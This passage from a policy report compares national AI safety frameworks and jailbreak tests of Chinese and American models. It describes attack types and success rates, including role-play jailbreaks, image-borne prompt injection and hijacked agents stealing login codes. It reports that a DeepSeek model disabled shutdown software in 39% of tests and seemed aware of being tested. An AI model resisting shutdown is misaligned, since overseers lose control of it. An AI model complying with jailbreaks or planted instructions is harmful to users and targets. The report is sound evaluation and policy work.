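| Test the application's resistance to direct and indirect prompt injection | Under "measure", evaluate security and resilience, including by red teaming against prompt injection |

A Singaporean company that has run these tests can tell an American customer that it has done the kind of work NIST suggests. It can also share the same report instead of starting again, which saves money and gives the two companies a common vocabulary.

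The company cannot claim that NIST has approved its product, because NIST's framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. Matching some of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 is not certification either, since an auditor would have to examine how the whole organisation manages AI. The crosswalk also matches activities rather than results, so the row would still be correct if the chatbot failed every test.

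### Japan's evaluation and red-teaming guides

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) publishes one guide on what to evaluate and another on how to attack a system. Both are for companies that develop or provide AI systems, mainly the managers responsible for those systems.

AISI Japan's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) sets out ten perspectives. Four concern a system's output and use: controlling toxic output, preventing falsehoods and manipulation, treating people fairly, and avoiding harm when someone uses the system for a high-risk or unplanned purpose. Three more are privacy, security, and robustness, which means stable output even when the input is unexpected. The remaining three are whether a company can explain the system's output, keeps its data in good order, and makes the system verifiable at every stage from training to use.

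AISI Japan published the current version, 1.20, in Japanese on 7 July 2026. It adds "observation and control" for agents, which means monitoring them continuously for problems, such as work outside their authority, and being able to stop or correct them.

The ransomware case would again fall into more than one of Japan's categories. Toxic output covers information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN weapons, and the test is whether the system withholds it or refuses. Resistance to adversarial prompts comes under robustness, and prompt injection comes under security. One security example is an attack that fails as typed text but may work when the same words appear in an image. Unlike the Starter Kit's five risks, Japan's categories explicitly include weapons and cyberattacks.

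The Japanese guide is vaguer about what counts as passing. Under several items, the company measures a score, such as how harmful the output is, then checks that "there is no problem" with it (スコアに問題がないか) and decides for itself what would be a problem.

The 2025 version also has a crosswalk that maps the ten perspectives to five publications, including NIST's profile and Singapore's Model Framework. A dot in the table means only that the other publication has some description related to that perspective. This helps readers find relevant passages, but it doesn't show that the two publications' requirements match.

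AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is more specific about procedure, with 15 steps in three stages: preparation, attack, and reporting and improvement. The red team first writes risk scenarios based on the system's design, its uses, the information it should protect and the evaluation perspectives. For the retailer, one scenario might be that a customer obtains malware. The team then works out which attacks could cause this, carries them out and keeps records. After the company has fixed the weaknesses, the team attacks again if necessary. In August 2026, AISI Japan still listed the March 2025 version as the latest, so the red-teaming guide had not been updated for agents as the evaluation guide had.

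Before the exercise, the company may ask staff to switch off monitoring temporarily or to ignore alerts. This avoids false alarms, but it means the exercise cannot show whether staff would have noticed a real attacker.

Japan is also working on shared tools. In October 2025, AISI Japan set up a task force to improve an environment for running safety evaluations, with members including the telecoms company NTT. The task force's report, *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026), warns against both unsafe AI and AI that is safe but so inconvenient that nobody wants it. The institute also works on conformity assessment (checking products against a standard), according to its *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). This work could eventually lead to certificates. For now, the guides leave most evaluation to the companies, though they recommend outside experts where independence matters.

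### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the president signed the enforcement decree, which supplies much of the detail, on 21 January, and it took effect the next day. Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the law has three tracks: transparency duties for generative AI, safety duties for frontier models and broader duties for "high-impact" AI.

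The safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations of cumulative training compute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the figure in operations per second, but Cooley's reading makes more sense because operations per second measure a computer's speed. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to the safety duties in South Korea.

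Under Article 32, the operator of a high-performance system may have to manage its risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report on how it has done so. These broad duties surely include some attention to jailbreaks, but they do not specify how much testing is enough. Articles 33 to 35 set separate duties for high-impact AI, including human oversight and a plan to protect users. Both sets of duties apply to a system that is both high-performance and high-impact.

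Korean officials called the country's legal safety duties for frontier AI a world first, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is true only if the EU is excluded, since its duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025. The science ministry refused to suspend the Korean obligations but promised to enforce them flexibly and to suspend fines temporarily, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

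The law matters at least as much to foreign companies as to Korean exporters. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance from the US International Trade Administration, tells American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in South Korea.

The Act is meant to promote the AI industry as well as regulate it. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes it as a framework for government support of AI development and for building trust. It is unclear whether the government offers or plans a certificate to help Korean models sell abroad, though one would fit the Act's aim of promoting the industry. A Korean developer that complies with the Act still has to meet the EU's requirements to sell in Europe.

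### The joint tests

Singapore, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore co-leads the network's work on testing, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, published by the country's digital ministry (MDDI).

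The table covers the two most recent of the network's three joint exercises, one on conversations and one on agents. The results come from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| | Conversations | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight | One larger closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
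| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Harm categories | Privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, jailbreaking | Fraud, leakage of sensitive information |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |

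In the conversation tests, safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category overall. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. If jailbreaks work partly because of mismatched generalisation, as Wei and colleagues argue, we would expect something like this, since safety training tends to cover English best.

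These results do not show that half of all jailbreaks succeed in these languages, because safe but irrelevant responses also counted as unacceptable. The category also included prompt injection, with goals such as revealing a password, which is far less serious than help with a weapon. The testers put the model's standing instructions and the attack into a single message, which made it harder for the model to tell which to obey. Vij and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and that the results come from one run per language.

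The exercise produced firmer evidence about automated judges. An AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, the highest rate of any language. Jailbreaks caused more disagreement than any other category in every non-English language where they were tested. Often the model gave a warning and then the harmful material anyway, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. A company that uses a toolkit with an AI judge should therefore have someone who speaks the language check a sample.

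The agent exercise had three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user made a harmless request but the agent came across a hidden malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, for example by emailing private information to someone with the same name as the intended recipient.

Even the best pass rates were below those for the weakest category in the conversation tests. But some failures had nothing to do with safety. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Each model had only 156 tasks per language. If those tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

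Another part of the exercise measured how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, rather than how well safeguards stopped them. The choice of benchmark affected the agents' success far more than their instructions or tools did, so comparing results from different countries' tests may be misleading.

### Whether anyone abroad accepts the results

There is no confirmed case of a foreign buyer or regulator accepting any of these tests as evidence that a product is safe. The joint exercises could hardly serve that purpose, because Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not say which scored higher, and both reports describe better methods, rather than the results, as the main aim.

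Singapore's pilot comes closest, because it involved real products and testers from several countries. For example, the British firm Advai tested CheckMate, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp. The pilot shows that some companies consider outside testing worth their time, but not that a customer bought anything because of a test.

Shared methods would make acceptance easier, and the network has been moving toward them. In December 2025 it agreed to focus on the science of evaluation and dropped "safety" from its name, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports. Its first joint guidance followed in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators and refers them to Singapore's Starter Kit for more on setting objectives. This is a modest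 sign of the kit's influence, since the other members considered it worth recommending.

But the guidance excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses. The network therefore has a common method for measuring what a model can do, but not yet for measuring how hard a model is to jailbreak. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that future guidance will focus particularly on agents.

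The EU's code of practice is one possible route to acceptance, because it requires independent evaluators for many of the most capable models. A qualified testing firm from Singapore or Japan could do that work. The firm would need different tests from those in the Starter Kit, because the kit's tests examine finished applications and the code covers the underlying models.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. In an article for the network, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should publish their methods but withhold sensitive details, including what they learn about jailbreaks. This is sensible, since a full report could help attackers. But a foreign regulator would then need either confidential access to those details or trust in the tester.

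## Chinese models abroad: safety frameworks and foreign trust

Chinese officials present the country's AI safety framework partly as a reason for foreigners to trust Chinese products. In an expert commentary accompanying version 2.0, the framework was expected to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand worldwide, according to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics. Meanwhile, foreign governments and researchers have tested Chinese models and found several very easy to jailbreak.

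### China's diplomatic effort

In 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment programme. TC260's stated purpose for its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* was to carry out the AI governance initiative. All three versions of the framework have an official English text. In version 3.0, TC260 calls on countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, partly through the new World AI Cooperation Organization.

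Some of the framework also seems intended for foreign governments. OhmyNews notes that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These principles might appeal to a government that buys technology from both China and the United States, though they would do little to help a company choose a chatbot.

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. In mid-2025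 it did not appear to be set up to test models, so foreign institutes could talk to its experts but had no test results from it to check.

Chinese companies have made safety promises as well. In July 2025, at a CnAISDA session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released a framework of industry commitments. It added international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models to the commitments from December 2024. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

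Chinese developers have published few safety results so far. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the time of launch. Companies may have run tests in private, and many of the 857 were presumably minor variants or released before the commitments. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, a foreign buyer looking for a particular Chinese model's safety results will usually find none from its developer.

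The most ambitious part of the effort is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, founded on 16 July 2026 when 29 states signed its agreement, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). The organisation is outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Two months later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the UN to play the main role in governing AI, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports. It isn't obvious how an organisation outside the UN fits with that aim.

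Three Chinese ministries and agencies released international plans at the same conference. *China unveils international AI ethics governance action plan at Shanghai conference* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the industry ministry's plan on AI ethics is meant as a "major public good" for the world. The CAC's plan concerned trustworthy agents. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian research institute ASPI, Alex Colville calls the conference a "shopfront" for both Chinese products and Chinese governance. He describes a centre in Malaysia, set up with the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, that showcases Chinese AI products and standards. Xi promised similar centres with the African Union, the Arab League and a Latin American bloc, as well as 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries.

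Offers like these probably explain the new organisation's membership better than the quality of China's risk list does. Joining it does not commit a government to accepting a Chinese safety test.

### Foreign or domestic readers

The framework is poor evidence of what Chinese regulators will do if it is mainly diplomacy, but if it is written mainly for Chinese readers, it is more likely to reflect what officials believe and to preview future rules.

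Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 was meant for a foreign or a domestic audience. The English translation, the stated link to Xi's initiative and calls to share information about threats all suggested a foreign one. But version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards, including finished ones on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC also released version 2.0 during its annual Cybersecurity Week, which Sheehan and Singer call "a thoroughly domestic event". At the UN General Assembly the following week, China instead introduced a rather vague initiative that encouraged other countries to copy its methods for spreading AI through the economy.

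Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was primarily a plan for the Chinese bureaucracy. Abroad, it let China lead by example but was not a step toward any particular agreement.

Version 3.0 largely fits this reading. It came out at Cybersecurity Week again, this time in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). But its foreign role has grown. Guo cited it the next day when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill everyone, and its principles now include a role for the World AI Cooperation Organization.

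The framework has a domestic purpose, but it can also be useful in diplomacy, because foreigners have more reason to trust rules that Chinese regulators apply at home than a text written for conferences. They would still need to know whether those rules produce safe models.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and security companies quickly jailbroke it. Fortune (2025) reports that the firm KELA got R1 to produce ransomware and instructions for making toxins and explosives, partly with a role-play attack that OpenAI had already patched in its recent models.

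Researchers at Cisco then used an automated attack to test the models on 50 harmful requests. According to SecurityWeek, R1 fulfilled all 50, OpenAI's o1 had an attack success rate of 26%, and the other models ranged from 36% to 96%. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be luck, but the gap between 100% and 96% could be, because a model with a true rate of 96% would fulfill all 50 requests about 13% of the time.

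A more thorough test came from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The table gives the main results on security and censorship. The last two rows come from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

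| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Agents following malicious instructions planted in their task | 12 times as often (R1-0528) | – |
| Hijacked agents trying to steal two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Answers that matched misleading Communist Party talking points | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

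The first row shows results for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. The second and third rows concern prompt injection. A company that built an email assistant on DeepSeek's models would therefore have risked customers misusing it and strangers turning it against those customers.

### Objections to the test

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, which can have filters that the weights lack. If a company's filters stopped nine out of ten harmful answers, a model that answers 94% of jailbroken requests would give users harmful answers to only about 9% of them, close to the American figure. CAISI could hardly have downloaded GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret, so those models may have had extra protection from filters.

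The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, the only American model in the test that anyone can download, but CAISI's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models.

For some users, though, testing the bare weights is appropriate. A hospital that installs DeepSeek's model on its own computers, for example, gets no filters unless it adds them. There is also some evidence that DeepSeek's own service was vulnerable. The company claimed that a "risk control system" had dealt with jailbreaks, but China Media Project's researchers used an old role-play trick on DeepSeek's website and got accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax in about five minutes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave them similar material, while OpenAI closed their accounts after a single attempt. The researchers found a serious weakness, but they did not measure how often the trick worked.

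The 94% and 8% figures are also limited because they come from a common jailbreak. Developers can train their models against published attacks, so the result partly measures how diligently each company fixes known problems. That is worth measuring, since most attackers start with known attacks. But the result does not mean American models are secure, because Britain's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system where it looked for one.

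Critics have also questioned CAISI's motives. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre, whose mandate includes supporting American industry, to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlights the phrase "adversary AI". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the evaluation a "political hit piece" against open-source AI and objects that it contains no evidence of spyware, backdoors or stolen data.

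Hartford is right that the evaluation does not show that DeepSeek is spying on anyone, and Lutnick's language went well beyond the results. But a model can be easy to jailbreak without containing a backdoor. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the 94% figure can run a similar test. Companies that did so earlier in the year got similar results.

China does not seem to have officially replied to the jailbreak figures. Chinese complaints have been about American policy more broadly, especially export controls on chips. PolicyCN reports that China regards these controls as attempts to preserve "technological hegemony".

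### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI has since published three more evaluations of Chinese models, the last of them jointly with Britain's institute.

| Published | Model | Main finding on ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | No published result |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | No published result |
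| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, but ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

The evaluation of V4 Pro is some evidence against the charge that CAISI only wants to discredit Chinese AI. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. It also left out jailbreaks, where the model would have been easy to criticize.

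The research organisation FAR.AI did test them. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that V4 Pro refused every plainly worded request for help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Jailbreaks that required little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One public jailbreak, written for an earlier DeepSeek model, worked without any changes, so DeepSeek had not fixed a known weakness. Colville also reports that Britain's institute found a user could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards simply by asking again.

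*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or attack networks, even without a jailbreak. The two institutes gave it a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

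The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. In a separate test of writing exploits for the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

These results show that K3 is less capable than the closed American models, but not that it is less dangerous. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on, so a criminal would have to jailbreak those models before using their abilities. The same criminal could use K3's abilities straight away. Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights within days of the test.

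### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, mostly over concerns about users' data. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended from February to April. Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, and Australia banned it from federal government devices. Both cited security, and a central concern was that data could reach China. None of the four gave jailbreaks as its main reason.

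Concerns about data and jailbreaks call for different remedies. A company worried about its data can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own computers, so that its data doesn't reach China. But it then loses whatever filters DeepSeek has on its own service, which may make the jailbreak problem worse. A better safety framework would not have satisfied the Italian regulator, whose complaint was about privacy law.

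None of this stopped DeepSeek's models from spreading. CAISI reported that their downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Most of that growth came before version 2.0 of the framework existed, so the framework can't have caused it. Price and open weights are more likely explanations. Many foreign users evidently adopt Chinese models without first checking how well the models resist misuse.

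### What Chinese testers have found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is the broadest Chinese study of dangerous abilities covered here. The laboratory tested 18 models (eight Chinese, nine American and one French). It looked at seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI agents.

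Each risk has a yellow line, an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line, where development or release should stop. No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion.

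The Shanghai laboratory's evaluation is serious work, and foreigners can compare it with their own because it partly used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The laboratory placed DeepSeek's R1-0528, one of the 18 models it tested, below every red line, while CAISI found that the same model answered 94% of malicious requests when jailbroken. Both results can be correct, because the laboratory mostly measured how much harm a model can do and CAISI measured how easily an attacker can get it to comply. A model with modest abilities and weak safeguards would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

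However, the study covers models available by July 2025, and its reassuring result on cyberattacks soon became outdated. A year later, Kimi K3 could take over a simulated company network on its own.

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing company with core members from Tsinghua University, published a test of a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier versions in several of the 34 evaluations. But in 39% of tests where it was warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software. The share fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

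Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its criticism more credible. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the findings illustrated problems common to large models rather than specific to DeepSeek. That is fair for the shutdown findings, since American models have behaved similarly. It would be harder to defend for jailbreaks, where CAISI found a large difference between DeepSeek's models and American ones.

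In October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Three months earlier, the British and American institutes had reported that K3's safeguards did not prevent attacks, so the company was at least working on the right problem. But the filtered model still scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, so it also needs to refuse harmful requests reliably. The score would reassure foreigners more if an outside tester had produced it.

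### Passing at home and failing abroad

DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, so it has presumably met the country's filing requirements. This doesn't contradict the foreign results, because China's test standard and CAISI's jailbreak test assess different things.

The most important difference is the wording of the questions. The Chinese test does not require any of them to contain a jailbreak. In FAR.AI's tests, V4 Pro refused every harmful request made in plain words, so it would have got full marks on a test without jailbreaks, but it complied almost every time when a jailbreak was used. That pattern fits the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

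In the Chinese test, the questions a model should refuse only have to cover political content and discrimination, whereas foreign testers ask about malware and weapons. A company preparing for the Chinese test therefore has good reason to focus on political content and discrimination. Training a model to avoid criticising the Communist Party may not teach it to refuse to write ransomware.

The two sides also test different things. The Chinese standard covers a whole service, including filters and account suspensions that do not come with downloaded weights. A copy running on a server in Brazil could therefore be unprotected against misuse even if the service in Beijing were well protected.

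Political answers that meet the Chinese standard can count against a model in CAISI's evaluations, and vice versa. The standard treats harm to the state's image as a risk, while CAISI counts agreement with misleading party narratives as a fault. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, it found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. Moonshot may have trained the model more carefully for the language that Chinese regulators are most likely to check. A foreign customer who reads both sets of answers could reasonably trust the model less because of the difference, even though the Chinese answers may be the ones that satisfy Chinese rules.

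## The frameworks compared: risk lists, jailbreaks and tests

### How AIR 2024 sorted the risks

AIR 2024 is a taxonomy of AI risks that researchers, mostly at American universities, built from 24 AI policies. Eight were government policies from China, the EU and the United States, and 16 came from nine AI companies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes how the researchers read each policy line by line, extracted every risk it named, merged different wordings of the same risk, and grouped the results into broader categories. They sorted the risks without language models, which might have invented some.

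The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. Help with breaking into a computer network, for example, falls under "network intrusion" at the fourth level, "confidentiality" at the third, "security risks" at the second, and "system and operational risks" at the first. The fourth level is long partly because the taxonomy pairs each kind of discrimination with each of 20 characteristics, such as age, and treats privacy in much the same way. These pairs make up 132 of the 314 categories, so the total is a poor guide to how many distinct dangers the policies describe.

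The researchers compared governments using the third level, which has 45 categories. They found 23 of these in the Chinese policies, 23 in the EU's and 20 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, although one passage in their paper gives 16 for the order. Only seven of the EU's 23 categories came with binding requirements.

The paper reports that all three governments share seven categories, but it lists ten. A companion paper by many of the same researchers, *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), has a slightly different list. Both lists include automated decisions about people, unsafe autonomous operation of systems such as power grids, advice in regulated fields such as medicine, misrepresentation, privacy violations and discrimination, but neither includes weapons or hacking.

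Some risk categories appeared in only one jurisdiction's policies. Only the Chinese policies mentioned disrupting social order, which covers content that subverts state power or damages state interests. AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of age, disability or economic situation was covered only by the EU. According to AIR 2024, harm to workers, such as job losses and excessive surveillance, appeared only in the US order, but according to the companion paper it is also in the EU's AI Act. Such findings evidently depend on how a researcher interprets a few sentences of law.

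The companies' lists were longer than the governments'. DeepSeek's was the most complete, perhaps because DeepSeek was the only one of the nine companies that served all three of China, the EU and the United States. Terms of use bind the user but don't make a model refuse requests, and when the US government tested DeepSeek's models the following year, they were far easier to jailbreak than American ones.

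### What has changed since 2024

The American part of AIR 2024 is out of date, because President Trump has since revoked the executive order. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no binding AI law to replace it by early 2026. Sheehan and Singer point to labour-market effects among the risks in version 2.0 of China's framework. AIR 2024 had found that concern only in American policy, as part of the order that was later revoked.

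Weapons and hacking have become much more prominent. China's framework, NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's code of practice, all published after AIR 2024, list both. But the 2025 version of China's test standard dropped a passage on malware and weapons.

Broader surveys find that policies cover security better than economic harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) reports that 684 US federal documents address security and robustness more often than most social, economic and environmental risks. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company policies from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. Economic risks averaged 0.30, and risks of misaligned or uncontrolled AI averaged 1.04. Franklin also scored each document on eight broader domains of risk, and only about three of the 168 resulting scores reached the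 top level, which requires enforcement. The scores are one person's judgements from April 2026, before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a comparison for auditors published in July, found strong coverage of AI agents only in frameworks written for them. Two months later, version 3.0 of China's framework added a separate group of risks for agents.

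### One jailbreak under eight frameworks

| Framework | Legal force | Risk categories and their basis | Place of jailbreaks | Test | If a product fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework 3.0 | Guidance | More than 28 risks in three classes, by source | "Injection attacks", a risk inherent in models | None of its own | Nothing automatic |
| China's test standard, GB/T 45654 | Recommended standard that supports a compulsory filing | 31, mostly by type of content | No category; providers monitor inputs for attacks | Three question banks; jailbreaks not required | The company may be unable to file, and so to launch |
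| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary | 12, on a mixed basis | Dangerous content; information security | Suggested red teaming, no pass mark | No penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Binding law with a voluntary code | Four compulsory risks, by type of large-scale harm, plus others the developer identifies | A test that safeguards must pass | Adversarial testing, with risk tiers the developer sets | Restriction or withdrawal; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
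| UK AI Security Institute | No power over developers | Six research areas | Safeguards | Attacks by government experts, if the developer agrees | The institute informs the developer |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Voluntary | Five, by how an application fails | Adversarial prompts, one of the five | The company's own tests before launch | The company decides |
| Japan's evaluation guide | Voluntary | Ten, by the qualities a system should have | Robustness | The company's own evaluation | The company decides |
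| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding law | Three sets of duties, by kind of system | No separate category | Risk management for the largest models, no set test | Fines, temporarily suspended |

Suppose a user uses a role-play story to get a popular chatbot to explain, step by step, how to break into a clinic's booking system, then breaks in and copies patients' records. The developer offers the chatbot to the public in all of these places and runs it on its own model, which is large enough to have "systemic risk" under EU law.

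Of these frameworks, only the EU's code sets a firm deadline for this case. The relevant risk is that a model helps with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. One clinic may be too small a target to qualify, but the same jailbreak might work against a hospital network. If the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. The developer must also reassess the risk and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. The European Commission can fine it for breaking the law.

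China's framework would class the jailbreak as an injection attack and the break-in as a result of spreading attack capability. It does not make anyone responsible for responding to this risk. Under the test standard, the explanation would probably count as "other content prohibited by law". The service provider should have been watching for malicious inputs, and it must act against a user who keeps sending them. But one successful jailbreak would not change the provider's test result.

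NIST's profile would put the break-in under information security and the jailbreak under dangerous content. It suggests that the company respond, for example by adding a filter, but sets no penalty. The US Commerce Department could still intervene by other means, as it did in June 2026.

Britain's institute could try to reproduce the jailbreak and report its findings, and the developer would then decide what to do. Singapore's guide would class the event as undesirable content that a user obtained with an adversarial prompt. Japan's would class it as toxic output and weak robustness. Under both guides, the company should fix the chatbot and test it again, but neither guide is binding.

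In South Korea, the safety duties for high-performance AI apply only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The operator of such a model has to manage the risk and could eventually face a fine.

The category therefore has little effect on who acts, which is nearly always the company behind the chatbot. Whether anyone can force the company to act matters more. Everywhere, the company would probably start by closing the user's account. More than ten of the 13 sets of company policies in AIR 2024 covered attacks on other computer systems.

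Experts within one country can also disagree about how to classify jailbreaks. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 523 cases by what triggered them. It attributes 255 to the model itself and 268, including jailbreaks, to deliberate action from outside. China's official framework treats jailbreaks as inherent in the model. Both choices are reasonable, since an outsider triggers a jailbreak but can succeed only because of a weakness in the model. In their analysis of one well-known role-play jailbreak, Jia and colleagues themselves mention the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

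### Turning the lists into a test

Legislators agree more about what developers should do than about how to measure it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four duties that recur in US state bills and foreign rules: adopting a safety framework, disclosing it, assessing risks and reducing them. None of these duties specifies how hard a model must be to jailbreak.

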